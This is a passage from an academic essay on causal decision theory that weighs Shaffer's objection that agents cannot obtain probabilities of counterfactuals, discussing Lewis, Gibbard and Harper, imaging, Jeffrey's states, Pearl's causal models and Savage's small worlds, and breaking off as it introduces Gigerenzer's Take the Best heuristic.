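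In the 1986 paper, Lewis answers two objections to the proof. The proof also works with any finite list of mutually exclusive things a person could learn, as long as C is one of them and none of them rules out A. With the die, the list could be "six", "one or two" and "three, four or five". This answers the objection that "it did not land six" is too vague to be everything she learns on some occasion. The result also holds if she never becomes quite certain of her evidence, as some might say sensible people never do. Suppose her credence in six rises by some amount x that leaves her short of certainty. Her credence in the conditional must then change in proportion to x, but her probability of six given even becomes (1/6 + x) / (1/2 + 3x/5), which traces a curve, so the two cannot stay equal.

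The mathematics is sound, but philosophers disagree about what it rules out. Lewis assumed that "if" means the same in every belief state, and he granted that his proofs do not apply to a conditional whose meaning shifts with the user's beliefs. Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, argues that the triviality results are no reason to reject the proposal, because they depend on too strong a view of what makes a constraint on credences a rational requirement. Schwarz thinks that an early proposal by Lewis is incomplete but escapes the results. On that proposal, one conditionalises on whatever a sentence presupposes before assigning it a probability.

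A more basic difficulty for Shaffer's purposes is that Lewis was writing about indicative conditionals, such as "if it landed even, it landed six", while the cook needs to know what *would* happen. Causal decision theorists already had good reason not to equate the probability of a counterfactual with a conditional probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested in a letter to Lewis in 1972 that expected utility should use probabilities of conditionals *in place of* conditional probabilities, because the two differ in cases like that of the man at the bar. If a causal theorist set them equal in every case, she would return to the evidential rule. Lewis's proof therefore rules out an equation she did not want, but a programmer still needs another way to find the probability of the counterfactual.

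### Bizet, Verdi and the tossed coin

Gibbard and Harper (1981) presented one of the first versions of causal decision theory in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. They start from the idea that a person weighing a decision should ask of each act "what would happen if he performed that act". Gallow points out in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that the earliest versions used counterfactuals and barely mentioned causation.

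They also worked out when the probability of a counterfactual does equal the conditional probability. Their argument uses two axioms. If A is true and C would be true if A were, then C is true. And to deny that C would be true if A were is the same as to say that C would be false. It follows that when an agent actually performs an act, "if I did this, that would result" is true exactly when the result comes about. Therefore

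P(A > C | A) = P(C | A).

If performing the act is also no evidence about whether the counterfactual is true, then P(A > C | A) is just P(A > C), and the equality follows.

The die example shows why this does not contradict Lewis. Suppose again that the person learns the die did not land six, and consider the statement "if it had landed even, it would have landed six". The probability that the die landed odd is now 3/5, and if it did, an even roll might still have been a six. If she gives that a probability of 1/3, her credence in the counterfactual is 3/5 · 1/3 = 1/5, whereas Lewis's proof needed it to be 0. The sum is then 1/6 + 5/6 · 1/5 = 1/3, so there is no contradiction. The equality holds before she learns anything but fails afterwards, and Gibbard and Harper never said it would always hold.

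Shaffer rejects their second axiom. He says it depends on conditional excluded middle, the principle that for any A and C, either C would be true if A were true, or C would be false if A were true. W. V. Quine gave a famous counterexample in 1950. Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. It seems wrong to say that they would have been Italian if they had been compatriots, and equally wrong to say that they would not. Shaffer adds that it is neither true that his cat would be Siamese if it were a pedigree nor true that it wouldn't be.

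These examples weaken the case for the equality less than he supposes. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, notes that on the usual account of counterfactuals the derivation needs only a weaker principle, which concerns cases where A is in fact true. Bizet and Verdi were not compatriots, so that principle does not apply to their case.

Gibbard and Harper's formula for expected utility weights the value of each outcome by the agent's credence that the act would lead to it. Suppose someone will pay $10 for tossing a fair coin, whether it lands heads or tails. If it is not true that the coin would land heads if tossed, and not true that it would land tails, then each counterfactual deserves a credence of 0, and the formula gives a guaranteed $10 an expected value of zero. Lewis thought that examples with coins were decisive against the principle that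 one of the two counterfactuals must be true.

He also proposed a repair, which Fusco sets out. The agent should consider what the *chances* would be if she acted. It is plainly true that if she tossed the fair coin, heads would have a chance of one half. If her credence is 0.8 that the coin is fair and 0.2 that it has two heads, she should use 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 as the probability of heads. Shaffer does not discuss this repair, although it fits his problem well, since a builder can often say how likely an act is to succeed without claiming that it definitely would or wouldn't. Others have kept the principle. Stalnaker held that one of the two counterfactuals about the coin is true even though nothing settles which, and *Conditionals in causal decision theory* (Cantwell 2013) adds to his account a picture of time as branching into several possible futures.

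The blog post *An argument against some causal decision theories* shows that counterfactuals can also cause trouble unrelated to excluded middle. In its example, you would like a walk only if it is dry, and it is pouring. You value a dry walk at 5, a wet one at −5, staying in when it rains at 1 and staying in when it is dry at 0. The dry state can be redescribed as "either it isn't raining, or you go for a walk if and only if you don't actually go for one". The added clause cannot be true in the actual world, so the utilities stay the same. Inside a counterfactual, however, "actually" still refers to the actual world. If you in fact stay at home, then in the counterfactual case where you walk, the clause is true because you walk there but don't actually walk.

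Suppose you are 80% sure you will stay in. The "dry" state then has a probability of at least 4/5 on the supposition that you walk, so Gibbard and Harper's formula gives walking a value of at least 4/5 × 5 − 1/5 × 5 = 3. Staying in gets at most 1. The formula recommends a walk in the rain because of how the states are worded. A programmer could ban the word "actually", but that would only be a patch, and she would want to know which other descriptions cause the same problem.

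### Moving probability to the nearest world

Lewis proposed his own account of what it means to suppose that something is true. A person's credences can be modeled as probabilities spread over possible worlds, each a complete way things might be. When she learns A, she drops the worlds where A is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest. When she only supposes A, Lewis suggested, she should move each world's probability to the nearest world where A is true. This is called imaging, and the probability of A > C is the total probability that ends up on worlds where C is true.

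As a test, suppose the man at the bar is as likely to order the third drink as not. His credences are then as follows.

| | Becomes a smoker | Never smokes |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Refuses | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The probability that he becomes a smoker, given that he orders, is 0.15/0.5, or 0.3. Imaging instead moves the 0.05 in the bottom row straight up, because in the nearest world where he orders, his personality is the same and he still takes up smoking. It moves the 0.45 up too, so the probability of smoking if he ordered is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2. The same steps in reverse give 0.2 if he refused. Ordering scores −19 and refusing −20, so he should have the drink, as causal decision theorists say.

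Shaffer objects that an agent using this method only pretends to change her beliefs. To know what probability C would have, he says, she must know what she would believe if she were certain of A. That is another counterfactual, and its probability under imaging would depend on what she would believe if she were certain that she was certain of A, and so on without end. He also thinks it makes little sense to multiply a real credence by a pretended one, which he compares to multiplying John's credence by James's.

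The regress does not look real, because the sum for the man at the bar used his present credences and a judgement about which worlds are nearest to which. He never had to predict his own beliefs, and a program could do the same arithmetic. The comparison with John and James is also unfair, because both numbers in each product come from one person's credences at one time.

Shaffer has a better point when he says that nobody has given a satisfactory account of what counts as a minimal change. The bottom row moved straight up because drinking does not cause smoking. If it did, some of the 0.45 would also have had to move left. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal relations guide where the probability goes in the philosopher James Joyce's version of imaging. Imaging turns causal beliefs into the numbers the formula requires, but somebody has to supply the beliefs. The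 same entry also gives reason to doubt Shaffer's claim that Lewis's decision theory depends on imaging, since it includes a formula of Lewis's from 1981 that contains no probabilities of conditionals.

### Conditionals as policies

Other philosophers and computer scientists treat a conditional as a policy for revising one's beliefs. On this view, "if I broke the rotten egg into the bowl, there would be no omelet" expresses the speaker's readiness to expect no omelet if they came to believe that the egg was rotten and in the bowl. The conditional itself is neither true nor false.

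Shaffer finds this implausible for the conditionals that matter in decisions. Whether a rotten egg would ruin an omelet is a question about eggs, and the cook could be wrong about it however orderly her policies were. He adds that a statement without a truth value cannot have a probability of being true, which would leave the formula without the probabilities it needs. That is a fair objection to using these accounts here, though some philosophers hold that a conditional can have a probability without a truth value. He also complains that such policies depend on what the agent already believes, and so cannot yield objective estimates of expected utility. This complaint seems misplaced, because expected utility in the theory he is criticising has always depended on what the agent believes.

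He also considers philosopher Vann McGee's approach, which starts from a non-standard concept of conditional probability. It gives no probabilities to conditionals inside other conditionals, or to combinations of conditionals. This is a serious limitation for planning. Even the cook with her saucer has to consider that if she broke the egg into it, then if the egg looked good and she added it to the others, she would have a six-egg omelet.

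Even if all these objections succeeded, they would show only that philosophers have no satisfactory theory of the probabilities of counterfactuals. Shaffer also needs to show that agents can't supply these probabilities, because his argument rests on the principle that nobody has a duty to do what she cannot. But most people, without any theory of conditionals, are very confident that a wine glass would break if they dropped it on a stone floor, and would bet on it at long odds. The lack of a theory is a more serious problem for programmers, because a person who has no rule to follow can rely on her sense of what would happen, while a program needs explicit rules for combining and revising these probabilities.

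### The plea of idealisation

A defender of decision theory can admit that real agents lack full causal knowledge and reply that the theory is an idealisation, like a physics problem without friction. According to Shaffer, the philosopher Paul Weirich has worked out this reply most fully. Weirich assumes full information to make decision problems tractable, then relaxes the assumption. A less informed agent estimates an act's utility from its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

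Shaffer accepts an idealised theory only if it simplifies a more realistic one and makes predictions close to that theory's. Classical mechanics, which assumes that a body's mass is constant, meets these conditions because it can be derived from relativity, where mass depends on velocity. Ptolemy added small circles, called epicycles, to the planets' orbits to match observations, but his astronomy fails the test because no better theory of planetary motion has epicycles as a special case. Epicycles were simply false, and Shaffer suspects the same of decision theory's assumption of full causal knowledge.

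His reason is that Weirich's more realistic theory has the same gap. The less informed agent must still have a list of the outcomes each act might lead to. If the list includes everything logically possible, it is the same for every act, and the agent knows only that something will happen. If the list is shorter, someone has used causal knowledge to shorten it.

The complaint about the long list leaves out probabilities. Two acts can have the same possible outcomes but differ greatly in how likely they make each one, just as a fair die and a loaded die have the same six faces. The complaint about the short list is stronger. Weirich's own formula, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, multiplies the probability of each state by the utility of the outcome the act would produce in that state. To work out that utility, an agent needs some idea of what the act would produce.

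Whether the comparison with Ptolemy is fair depends on whether it makes sense to assign probabilities to counterfactuals. If it does, Savage's matrix is a respectable idealisation of the realistic theory. It covers the case where the agent is certain of one outcome in each cell, much as classical mechanics approximates relativity at low speeds. If it doesn't, there is no realistic theory for the matrix to simplify.

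### Toy worlds and the frame problem

Machines built on decision theory sometimes work. Shaffer says this is because their programmers gave them the causal knowledge they needed and put them in simple, controlled surroundings where that knowledge was correct. Such a machine can do well in a simulated world of toy blocks, or as an expert system that answers questions in a narrow field. He says agents in the real world have to act on very incomplete knowledge and learn from their mistakes, and he cites the failures of robotics as evidence.

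This explanation fits the monkey, whose operators all came from a person, and it fits Pathfinder well enough. The builders of those systems could accept it too, since they claimed only that the theory was the right way to use knowledge, not that it would supply the knowledge. Shaffer's remark about robotics is weak support, because he made it in 2008 without naming a robot, and a robot can fail from poor vision or clumsy hands as well as from ignorance of causes. He concludes that builders should look to simple rules of thumb, which an agent can use without considering any counterfactuals.

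He also says that his problem resembles the frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes also described in 1969. They wanted a program to use logic to work out the results of its acts. A programmer can easily state that pushing a box changes its location. But the program also has to conclude that the bananas are still hanging from the ceiling, the door is still shut and the other boxes have not moved, and none of this follows from the statement about the box. With ten kinds of act and a hundred facts, a programmer might need nearly a thousand extra statements, almost all of them to specify that a particular act leaves a particular fact unchanged.

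The monkey's planner avoided this by following the rule that whatever an operator does not list as changed stays the same. This rule saves a great deal of writing, but it fails when an act has a side effect that nobody listed. If a lamp is standing on the box, pushing the box moves the lamp too, but the planner's model will still have the lamp in its old position.

McCarthy and Hayes asked how to write down concisely what a programmer already knows about the effects of acts, whereas Shaffer's agent may not know those effects at all. Both problems arise in finding the nearest world in which an act is performed. In the nearest world where the monkey pushes the box, everything that pushing doesn't affect is as it was before, which may or may not include the lamp. A program can find that world only if it can already tell what pushing changes.

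## The case that the missing causal knowledge can be written into the theory

Shaffer's case rests on the claims that the decision matrix leaves out what the agent believes about causes and that nobody knows a coherent way to add it. Savage had answered the first claim decades earlier, in a remark about his omelet example.

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, imagines someone who knows so little about cooking that he isn't sure whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet. He can't fill in the cell for breaking a rotten egg into the bowl. Savage solves this by splitting the states. The egg is either good or rotten, and a rotten egg either would or wouldn't spoil the omelet, so there are four states, each with a definite outcome for every act. The table below uses the reworked utilities from Shaffer's example and assumes that a harmless rotten egg leaves a five-egg omelet.

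| Act | Good egg; rotten eggs spoil omelets | Good egg; rotten eggs are harmless | Rotten egg; rotten eggs spoil omelets | Rotten egg; rotten eggs are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Saucer | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Bin | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose the cook thinks the egg is as likely to be good as rotten, and her credence that rotten eggs spoil omelets is q. The bowl then scores 5 − 2q, the saucer 4.25 and the bin 3.5. She should break the egg into the saucer to inspect it if q is above 0.375, and straight into the bowl if q is lower. She doesn't have to know whether rotten eggs spoil omelets, as long as she has thought of the question and has some degree of belief about the answer.

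Shaffer's odd laws can go into the states in the same way, and the cook can then calculate the value of learning which laws hold. Suppose her credence in the ordinary laws is r and she can find out which laws hold without losing any utility. She would then use the saucer under the ordinary laws and the bin under the odd ones, for an expected utility of 4.25r + 3.5(1 − r). At the threshold of r = 5/8, that is about 3.97, compared with 3.5 without the information. The information is therefore worth about 0.47, which she could compare with the utility she would lose by experimenting on a spare egg.

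Savage thought it "obvious that this solution works in the greatest generality", but added that a thorough analysis might not be trivial. Shaffer quotes the passage without the qualification, then criticizes Jeffrey's more detailed version of the idea.

### Jeffrey's conversion

Jeffrey noted that Savage's framework requires each act to have exactly one outcome in each state, and the probabilities of the states to be the same whichever act the agent performs. His example is a smoker deciding whether to quit, with "lives to 65" and "dies before 65" as the states. These states meet the first requirement but not the second, because smoking affects how long people live. Jeffrey's remedy was to define each state by what would happen if the smoker quit and what would happen if the smoker continued.

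| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | lives | lives | dies | dies |
| Quit | lives | dies | lives | dies |

In State 3, for instance, he would die early if he smoked and live if he quit. His decision can't change which state he is in, because each state already specifies the results of both decisions.

Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, use nearly the same table for smoking and cancer. They remark that these states have no familiar names and that nobody can observe which one is actual. A smoker who quits never finds out for certain what would have happened if he had kept smoking.

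With n acts and m possible outcomes, there are mⁿ states, because each state assigns one of the m outcomes to each act. Ten acts and five outcomes give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625 states. No expert could supply a credence for each, even answering as quickly as Nathwani did for Pathfinder's builders.

Fortunately, the expected-utility rule does not need them all. Suppose the smoker's credences in the four states are 0.60, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.10. His probability of living to 65 is then 0.65 if he smokes and 0.85 if he quits. Credences of 0.65, 0, 0.20 and 0.15 give the same two totals, and so the same decision. In general, writing k for a state of this kind,

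Σ P(k) · u(outcome of a in k) = Σ P(a would lead to o) · u(o),

where the first sum runs over states and the second over outcomes. The programmer therefore needs only the outcome probabilities for each act taken separately. Five probabilities that add up to one contain four free numbers, so ten acts require 40 numbers instead of nearly ten million.

On Shaffer's reading, Jeffrey thought that the conversion made causal knowledge unnecessary, because the agent could take these probabilities from statistics, such as how many smokers live to 65. Shaffer objects that using statistics gives the wrong answer in cases like the man at the bar, where the records yield 0.3 and 0.1. The man knows that the drink has no influence, so he should give no credence to the states in which it makes a difference, and the two probabilities should therefore be equal.

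That is a good reason not to fill the table with raw frequencies, but it is not an objection to the table itself. The man can enter 0.2 in both places instead of 0.3 and 0.1. Each of Jeffrey's states is a conjunction of deliberative counterfactuals, such as "he would die if he smoked and live if he quit", so an agent who assigns credences to the states has stated her causal beliefs. She can therefore complete the table, provided that such credences make sense.

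### The completed formula

Jeffrey's states build every causal belief into the columns. It is usually more convenient to keep the ordinary states, such as a good or rotten egg, and list the possible laws separately. The expected utility of an act a is then

E(a) = Σ P(L, s) · P(o | do(a), s, L) · u(o),

where the sum runs over all the laws L, states s and outcomes o. The middle factor is the probability that o would result if the agent did a, given that s and L hold.

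This differs from Shaffer's formula in two ways. First, his formula has only one outcome for each act and state, so it omits part of the value whenever the outcome is uncertain. Suppose that when the cook breaks a good egg, one time in ten a piece of shell falls in and lowers the omelet's utility from 6 to 5. Shaffer's formula gives 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 for that state, leaving out the case where shell falls in. Summing over outcomes gives 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.9.

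He also multiplies P(s) by P(L), which assumes that the egg's state and the laws are independent. The cook may not regard them as independent. If she has just eaten a good omelet made with eggs from the same box, then either the box is fresh or rotten eggs are harmless, and evidence against one is evidence for the other. The joint credence P(L, s) allows for this dependence.

### Calculating the effects of an act

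A causal model gives a program a rule for calculating the middle factor. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, explains the method with an example of Pearl's. A court may order an execution (U). If it does, a captain signals (C) to two riflemen, who fire (X and Y) if and only if he signals, and either shot is enough to kill the prisoner (D). With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the equations are

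C = U, X = C, Y = C, D = max(X, Y).

Someone who learns that the first rifleman didn't fire can infer that the captain gave no signal, so the second rifleman didn't fire either and the prisoner is alive. But to work out what would happen if he refused to fire, the first rifleman should replace the equation X = C with X = 0 and leave the other equations alone. If the court has ordered the execution, the captain still signals, the second rifleman still fires and the prisoner dies. If the probability of an order is one half, P(D = 1 | X = 0) is 0, but P(D = 1 | do(X = 0)) is one half.

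When a model has probabilities instead of equations, the program multiplies the same conditional probabilities as in a belief network but leaves out the one for the variable it has set. This calculation requires the arrows to represent causes, which a belief network does not.

A program can also make one intervention after another, so it can evaluate the nested conditionals that Shaffer rightly said planning needs. According to Stern, Rachel Briggs showed in 2012 that this has the odd consequence that "B" doesn't always follow from "if A, then B" and "A". Suppose the court gave the order and both riflemen fired. Setting X to 1 and then C to 0 leaves D at 1, so if the first rifleman had fired, then the prisoner would have died even if the captain hadn't signalled. The first rifleman did fire. Yet it is false that the prisoner would have died if the captain hadn't signalled, because setting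 C to 0 alone stops both men from firing.

Stern proposes a general theory of counterfactuals that allows for this failure. A planner does not need the inference because it calculates the results of each plan directly from the equations.

### When the causal structure is unknown

The rifleman knows how the execution works. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*, consider an agent who doesn't know the causal model that controls her surroundings. They prove a counterpart of Savage's representation theorem: if her preferences satisfy certain axioms, she ranks acts as if she had a credence P(g) in each causal model g in some family, and used

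E(a) = Σ u(o) · [ Σ P(g) · P(o | do(a), g) ],

where the inner sum runs over models and the outer one over outcomes.

In the example of the man at the bar, two causal models fit the records equally well. In one, his personality causes both the drinking and the smoking, so the probability that he smokes is 0.2 whether or not he orders a drink, as it was under imaging. In the other, the drink itself causes him to smoke, so the probability is 0.3 if he orders and 0.1 if he refuses.

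If his credence in the second model is c, ordering scores −19 − 10c and refusing scores −20 + 10c, so he should order only if c is below 0.05. Even a slight suspicion that the drink is a cause should stop him, because avoiding smoking matters to him a hundred times as much as the drink does.

Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues add an axiom that choosing an act amounts to intervening on a variable in the true causal model, so their theorem does not settle whether he should use the causal rule. They explicitly take no side in the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory. They also assume that the model leaves out no causes of its variables. Considering every possible structure would take a lot of computation, because there are 29,281 ways to connect five variables with arrows without forming a loop, and about 4 × 10¹⁸ ways to connect ten.

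### Defining cause from choice

Heckerman and Shachter defined causation using Savage's acts, states and outcomes, instead of adding it to decision theory. On their definition, a decision is a cause of something if the decision maker believes that thing could turn out differently depending on what she chooses. The smoker, for example, believes that his decision is a cause of whether he lives to 65 if he gives any credence to State 2 or State 3.

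They wanted such a definition because they thought Pearl's notion of an intervention already relied on knowledge of causes. Suppose someone tests whether wealth makes a person happy by giving him a large sum of stolen money and telling him it is stolen. If he has a conscience, the gift affects his happiness directly as well as through his wealth, so it isn't a clean intervention on wealth. But nobody could tell this without knowing something about what makes him happy.

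The definition also has to cover causes that nobody chooses. People say, for example, that a person's sex is a cause of breast cancer. Heckerman and Shachter require such a claim to specify a decision that could change both the person's sex and whether they get breast cancer. The claim may be true with respect to genetic surgery at conception and false with respect to a sex-change operation at birth.

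Causal beliefs then become restrictions on which states are possible. In one of their examples, a doctor recommends for or against a treatment, and the patient may or may not take it and may or may not recover. Two acts, each with four possible outcomes, give 4² = 16 states. If the recommendation can affect recovery only by affecting whether the patient takes the treatment, four of these states are impossible. In one of them, the patient takes the treatment regardless but recovers only if the doctor recommends it.

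So Savage's theory has room for causal beliefs, and a completed table already contains them. But Heckerman and Shachter take as given the mapping from acts and states to outcomes, which Shaffer's ignorant agent lacks. Their definition identifies the information she needs but doesn't provide it.

### Probabilities that avoid triviality

Lewis's triviality proof rules out only the conditional probability, which causal decision theorists did not want as a general answer. They had already proposed several coherent alternatives when Shaffer made his second claim, that none was known. Gallow compares these alternatives in detail.

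Lewis's own proposal, from 1981, was that an agent should divide her credence among dependency hypotheses. Each is a complete account of how the things she cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. The value of an act is then

U(a) = Σ P(K) · V(a & K),

where the sum runs over the dependency hypotheses K, and V(a & K) is how good it would be to do a if K were true. For the man at the bar, who is sure that the drink has no influence, the two hypotheses are that he will become a smoker whatever he orders and that he will not become one whatever he orders. With credences of 0.2 and 0.8, ordering scores −19 and refusing −20, the same as under imaging. The calculation contains no probability of a conditional, so triviality is not a threat to it.

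A dependency hypothesis plays much the same role as one of Jeffrey's states, except that it can specify the chances of the outcomes instead of a definite outcome. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* lists the dependency hypotheses as a component of every decision problem, alongside the acts, outcomes, credences and utilities. Shaffer said this kind of complete description was missing.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms found unexplained counterfactuals ambiguous, so he defined their probabilities in terms of chance. On his account, the probability that C would happen if the agent did A is the chance of C given A, averaged over the possible states of the factors outside her influence and weighted by her credence in each. Suppose she tosses a fair coin and sees it land tails. Her probability of heads given that she tossed it is now 0, but the probability that it would land heads if she tossed it,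 judged by the chances just before the toss, is still one half. The two probabilities differ once she learns the result, as they did with the die, so Lewis's proof does not apply.

Triviality returns if one also insists that the *chance* of a counterfactual always equals the conditional chance. Chances change as events unfold, much as credences change with evidence, so Lewis's argument can be repeated for chances. A decision maker does not need that principle, because she calculates with her credences about ordinary chances, not with the chance of a conditional.

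Some counterfactuals may have no definite chance either. Joyce thinks there is no answer to how likely it is that a child you never had would have become a dentist. In such cases he sets limits on the probability. If an agent has a credence of 0.6 that an act would give success a chance of one half, and 0.4 that there is no fact about the chance, her probability of success must lie between 0.3 and 0.7. These limits may not settle which act is best, but they are still a usable constraint.

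### Imaging without the regress

Shaffer's regress does not arise for imaging, because the method needs only the agent's present credences and her beliefs about what acts would do. Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, writes the theory in a form that keeps these ingredients apart. The utility of an act is the product of three things:

U(a) = C · would(a) · D.

C lists her credences in the possible worlds, and D lists how desirable each world is. The matrix between them has a row for each world, which gives the probability that the act would bring about each possible world if the row's world were actual. Multiplying C by the matrix averages the rows, weighted by her credences. Since each row adds up to one, the resulting probabilities do too, which answers the charge of incoherence.

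The agent can leave out the revised credences by multiplying the last two factors first. For the man at the bar, ordering would bring about a result worth −99 in any world where he becomes a smoker and 1 in any other. Weighting these values by his actual credences, 0.2 and 0.8, gives −19 again.

Somebody still has to fill in the matrix, and ordinary language can be a poor guide. In one of Gallow's examples, Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other contains coal. You have a decorative sticker to put on either gift, and an oracle who sees the future tells you that the gift you put it on contains the toy. Santa has already packed the gifts, so the sticker can't affect what is in them, even though it is tempting to think that if you put it on your own gift, the toy would be in it. Gallow therefore holds the contents fixed when he works out what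 each choice would bring about, which makes the two choices equally good.

### What to hold fixed

Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that counterfactuals should replace causation in decision theory. In one of his examples, which Gallow discusses, you want a window broken and someone has just thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw a rock too, yours will deflect the first one and break the window instead. Your throw would cause the window to break, but it would break without your throw too. If a broken window is worth 10 and the effort of throwing subtracts 1, throwing scores 9 and doing nothing scores 10.

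Hedden concludes that a choice should depend on how things would differ, not on what the act causes. Gallow agrees about the choice but thinks causal decision theory already recommends it. The theory evaluates your choice by whether it *influences* whether the window breaks, which it does not, even though your rock might be the one that breaks it. For a programmer, the dispute is mostly about names, since either side would have her record the difference each act makes.

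A more troublesome case is an act that could happen only if the laws of nature or the past were different. Schwarz, in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, discusses Cian Dorr's example of Frank, who has spent his life defending a true theory on which the laws of nature are deterministic. Frank would like to give $1,000 to charity but is fairly sure that he won't. If the past and the laws determine that he keeps the money, he could give it away only if one of them were different. By Lewis's standards for counterfactuals, it would be the laws. So if Frank gave the money, he would have devoted his life to a false theory, and by Gibbard and Harper's formula, he should keep it.

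Dorr would hold the laws fixed and let the past vary, but that causes the same trouble for someone who has staked his life on a claim about the past. Jordan Howard Sobel's definition counts only what the act would cause and whatever is true anyway. Schwarz points out that this can leave possibilities out of the sum, so the probabilities add up to less than one. An act certain to have a value of 1 could then score less than 1, much as the eggshell disappeared from Shaffer's formula.

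The completed formula avoids Frank's problem by averaging over the possible laws, weighted by his present credences, which are the same for every act, so giving to charity can't make his theory false. But this works only if L and s don't determine the act. If they described every law and the whole past of a deterministic world, they would determine what Frank does, and the probability of an outcome given that he did something else would be hard to interpret. Kitchen robots are unlikely to need such detailed states.

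### Choices that reveal causes

Another difficulty arises when an agent's choice gives her evidence about what her acts would cause. In a case Andy Egan published in 2007 and Fusco analyses, Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator. She wants to shoot only if she will hit him. A brain lesion makes people murderous and bad at aiming. Mary is fairly confident that she doesn't have the lesion, and she doesn't expect to shoot.

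Suppose her credence that she has the lesion is 0.2. People with it shoot 80% of the time and hit with 10% of their shots, and people without it shoot 5% of the time and hit with 90% of their shots. Her credence that she would hit if she shot is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74. If a hit is worth 10, a miss −10 and not shooting 0, then shooting has an expected value of 4.8, and under causal decision theory she should shoot.

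But if she learned that she was going to shoot, her credence that she had the lesion would rise to 0.16/0.20 = 0.8. Her credence that she would hit would fall to 0.26, and shooting would score −4.8. Egan thinks she should not shoot. It seems sensible for her to use the credence she will have once she knows what she is doing, because that credence is based on more evidence.

Fusco shows that this change turns causal decision theory into evidential decision theory. The new credence is P(A > C | A), which Gibbard and Harper's axioms imply is equal to P(C | A). An agent who updates on each act before evaluating it is therefore using the evidential rule, and the man at the bar must refuse his drink. Fusco proves the same result for Lewis's version, which uses counterfactuals about chances. The completed formula also reduces to the evidential one if P(L, s) is replaced by P(L, s | a) and the act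 gives no further evidence about the outcome once L and s are known.

A causal decision theorist can reply that Egan's argument covertly applies evidential decision theory, and that Mary should use 0.74. Fusco prefers to question whether agents should revise their credences about chance counterfactuals by the usual rule of conditioning on what they learn, though she doesn't fully develop the idea. Both replies have drawbacks. The first has Mary act on a credence she knows she will give up as soon as she decides, and the second requires a new account of learning. But both of Mary's numbers are coherent probabilities of the same counterfactual, so the dispute is about the choice rule and doesn't support Shaffer's claim that such probabilities can't be had.

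### Choosing the small world

These methods all start from a list of variables that somebody has chosen. Savage called the simplified world such a list describes a small world. He had no general rule for choosing one, but he worked out what would make one satisfactory. In his example, Jones can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars, and the small world treats these as three certain outcomes. In the larger world, how much he enjoys the convertible depends on whether he gets a holiday somewhere warm, and he will regret buying either car if someone in his family falls ill. An outcome in the small world is therefore an act with uncertain results in the larger one.

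A small world is fully satisfactory only if the probabilities and utilities inferred from choices within it match those of the larger world. Savage found that they may not match even when the choices satisfy all his axioms. Suppose Jones thinks that a warm summer is as likely as a cold one, and that having a convertible is worth 3 to him in a warm summer and 1 in a cold one. He will value a lottery ticket that wins a convertible if the summer is warm three times as highly as one that wins it if the summer is cold. Someone who treats the convertible as a prize of fixed value will then infer that his credence in a warm summer is

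(0.5 × 3) / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.75.

The small world leaves out how the weather affects his enjoyment of the car, and this omission produces a mistaken probability. His choices are consistent, so consistency checks will not reveal the mistake.

It is difficult for a machine to choose its own small world because there are so many possibilities. Star (2013), in *Generating Decision Structures and Causal Explanations For Decision Making*, whose references stop in 1988, considers a robot with a general database of facts and rules, most of them irrelevant to the decision it faces. The robot must work out which events matter, how they are connected and what numbers to attach to them. If there are m events that may or may not occur, there are 2ᵐ possible worlds. A rule about where an act might lead picks out a set of those worlds, so the number of possible rules is 2 raised to the power 2ᵐ.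 Just four chance events and one decision give 32 worlds and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules.

These numbers rule out generating and testing every candidate, but a better search may still exist. Star proposes narrowing the search by adding knowledge about causes to the database. He tried this with a simple program that planned the launch of a breakfast cereal and then had to explain why the launch had failed. It failed because shops gave the cereal 10 inches of shelf space instead of the usual four feet. Star reports that the program became more efficient as he added causal constraints. But almost every number in the failed launch differed from the plan, and the program could single out the shelf space only by reducing the numbers to simple categories and treating the tax rate and the firm's discount rate as fixed background conditions. Classifying the numbers this way already required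 some knowledge of what makes a cereal fail.

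## The case for building agents on simpler or resource-bounded rules

Even a machine with a correct causal model must finish its calculation in time to act. Some researchers conclude that real agents, human or artificial, should not run the textbook calculation. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, following Herbert Simon, would replace it with simple rules of thumb, or heuristics. The philosopher John Pollock kept probabilities and utilities but gave up the search for the best plan. Eric Horvitz, one of Pathfinder's builders, counted the drawbacks of thinking longer as part of the decision. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian then used expected utility to choose the agent's program rather than its individual acts.

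### Take the Best

Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, proposed in the 1950s that people satisfice rather than maximise. A satisficer decides what would be good enough and takes the first option that meets that standard. Someone selling a car, for instance, might accept the first offer above £3,000 without estimating what later buyers would pay. Simon thought such a rule had to suit both the agent's abilities and its surroundings. The seller's rule works well only where offers of that size are fairly common.

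Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, turned this idea into programs precise enough to test. Their best-known rule, Take the Best, answers questions such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. It relies on cues, which are facts that a city either has or lacks, such as a football team in the top league. The validity of a cue is

validity = R / (R + W),

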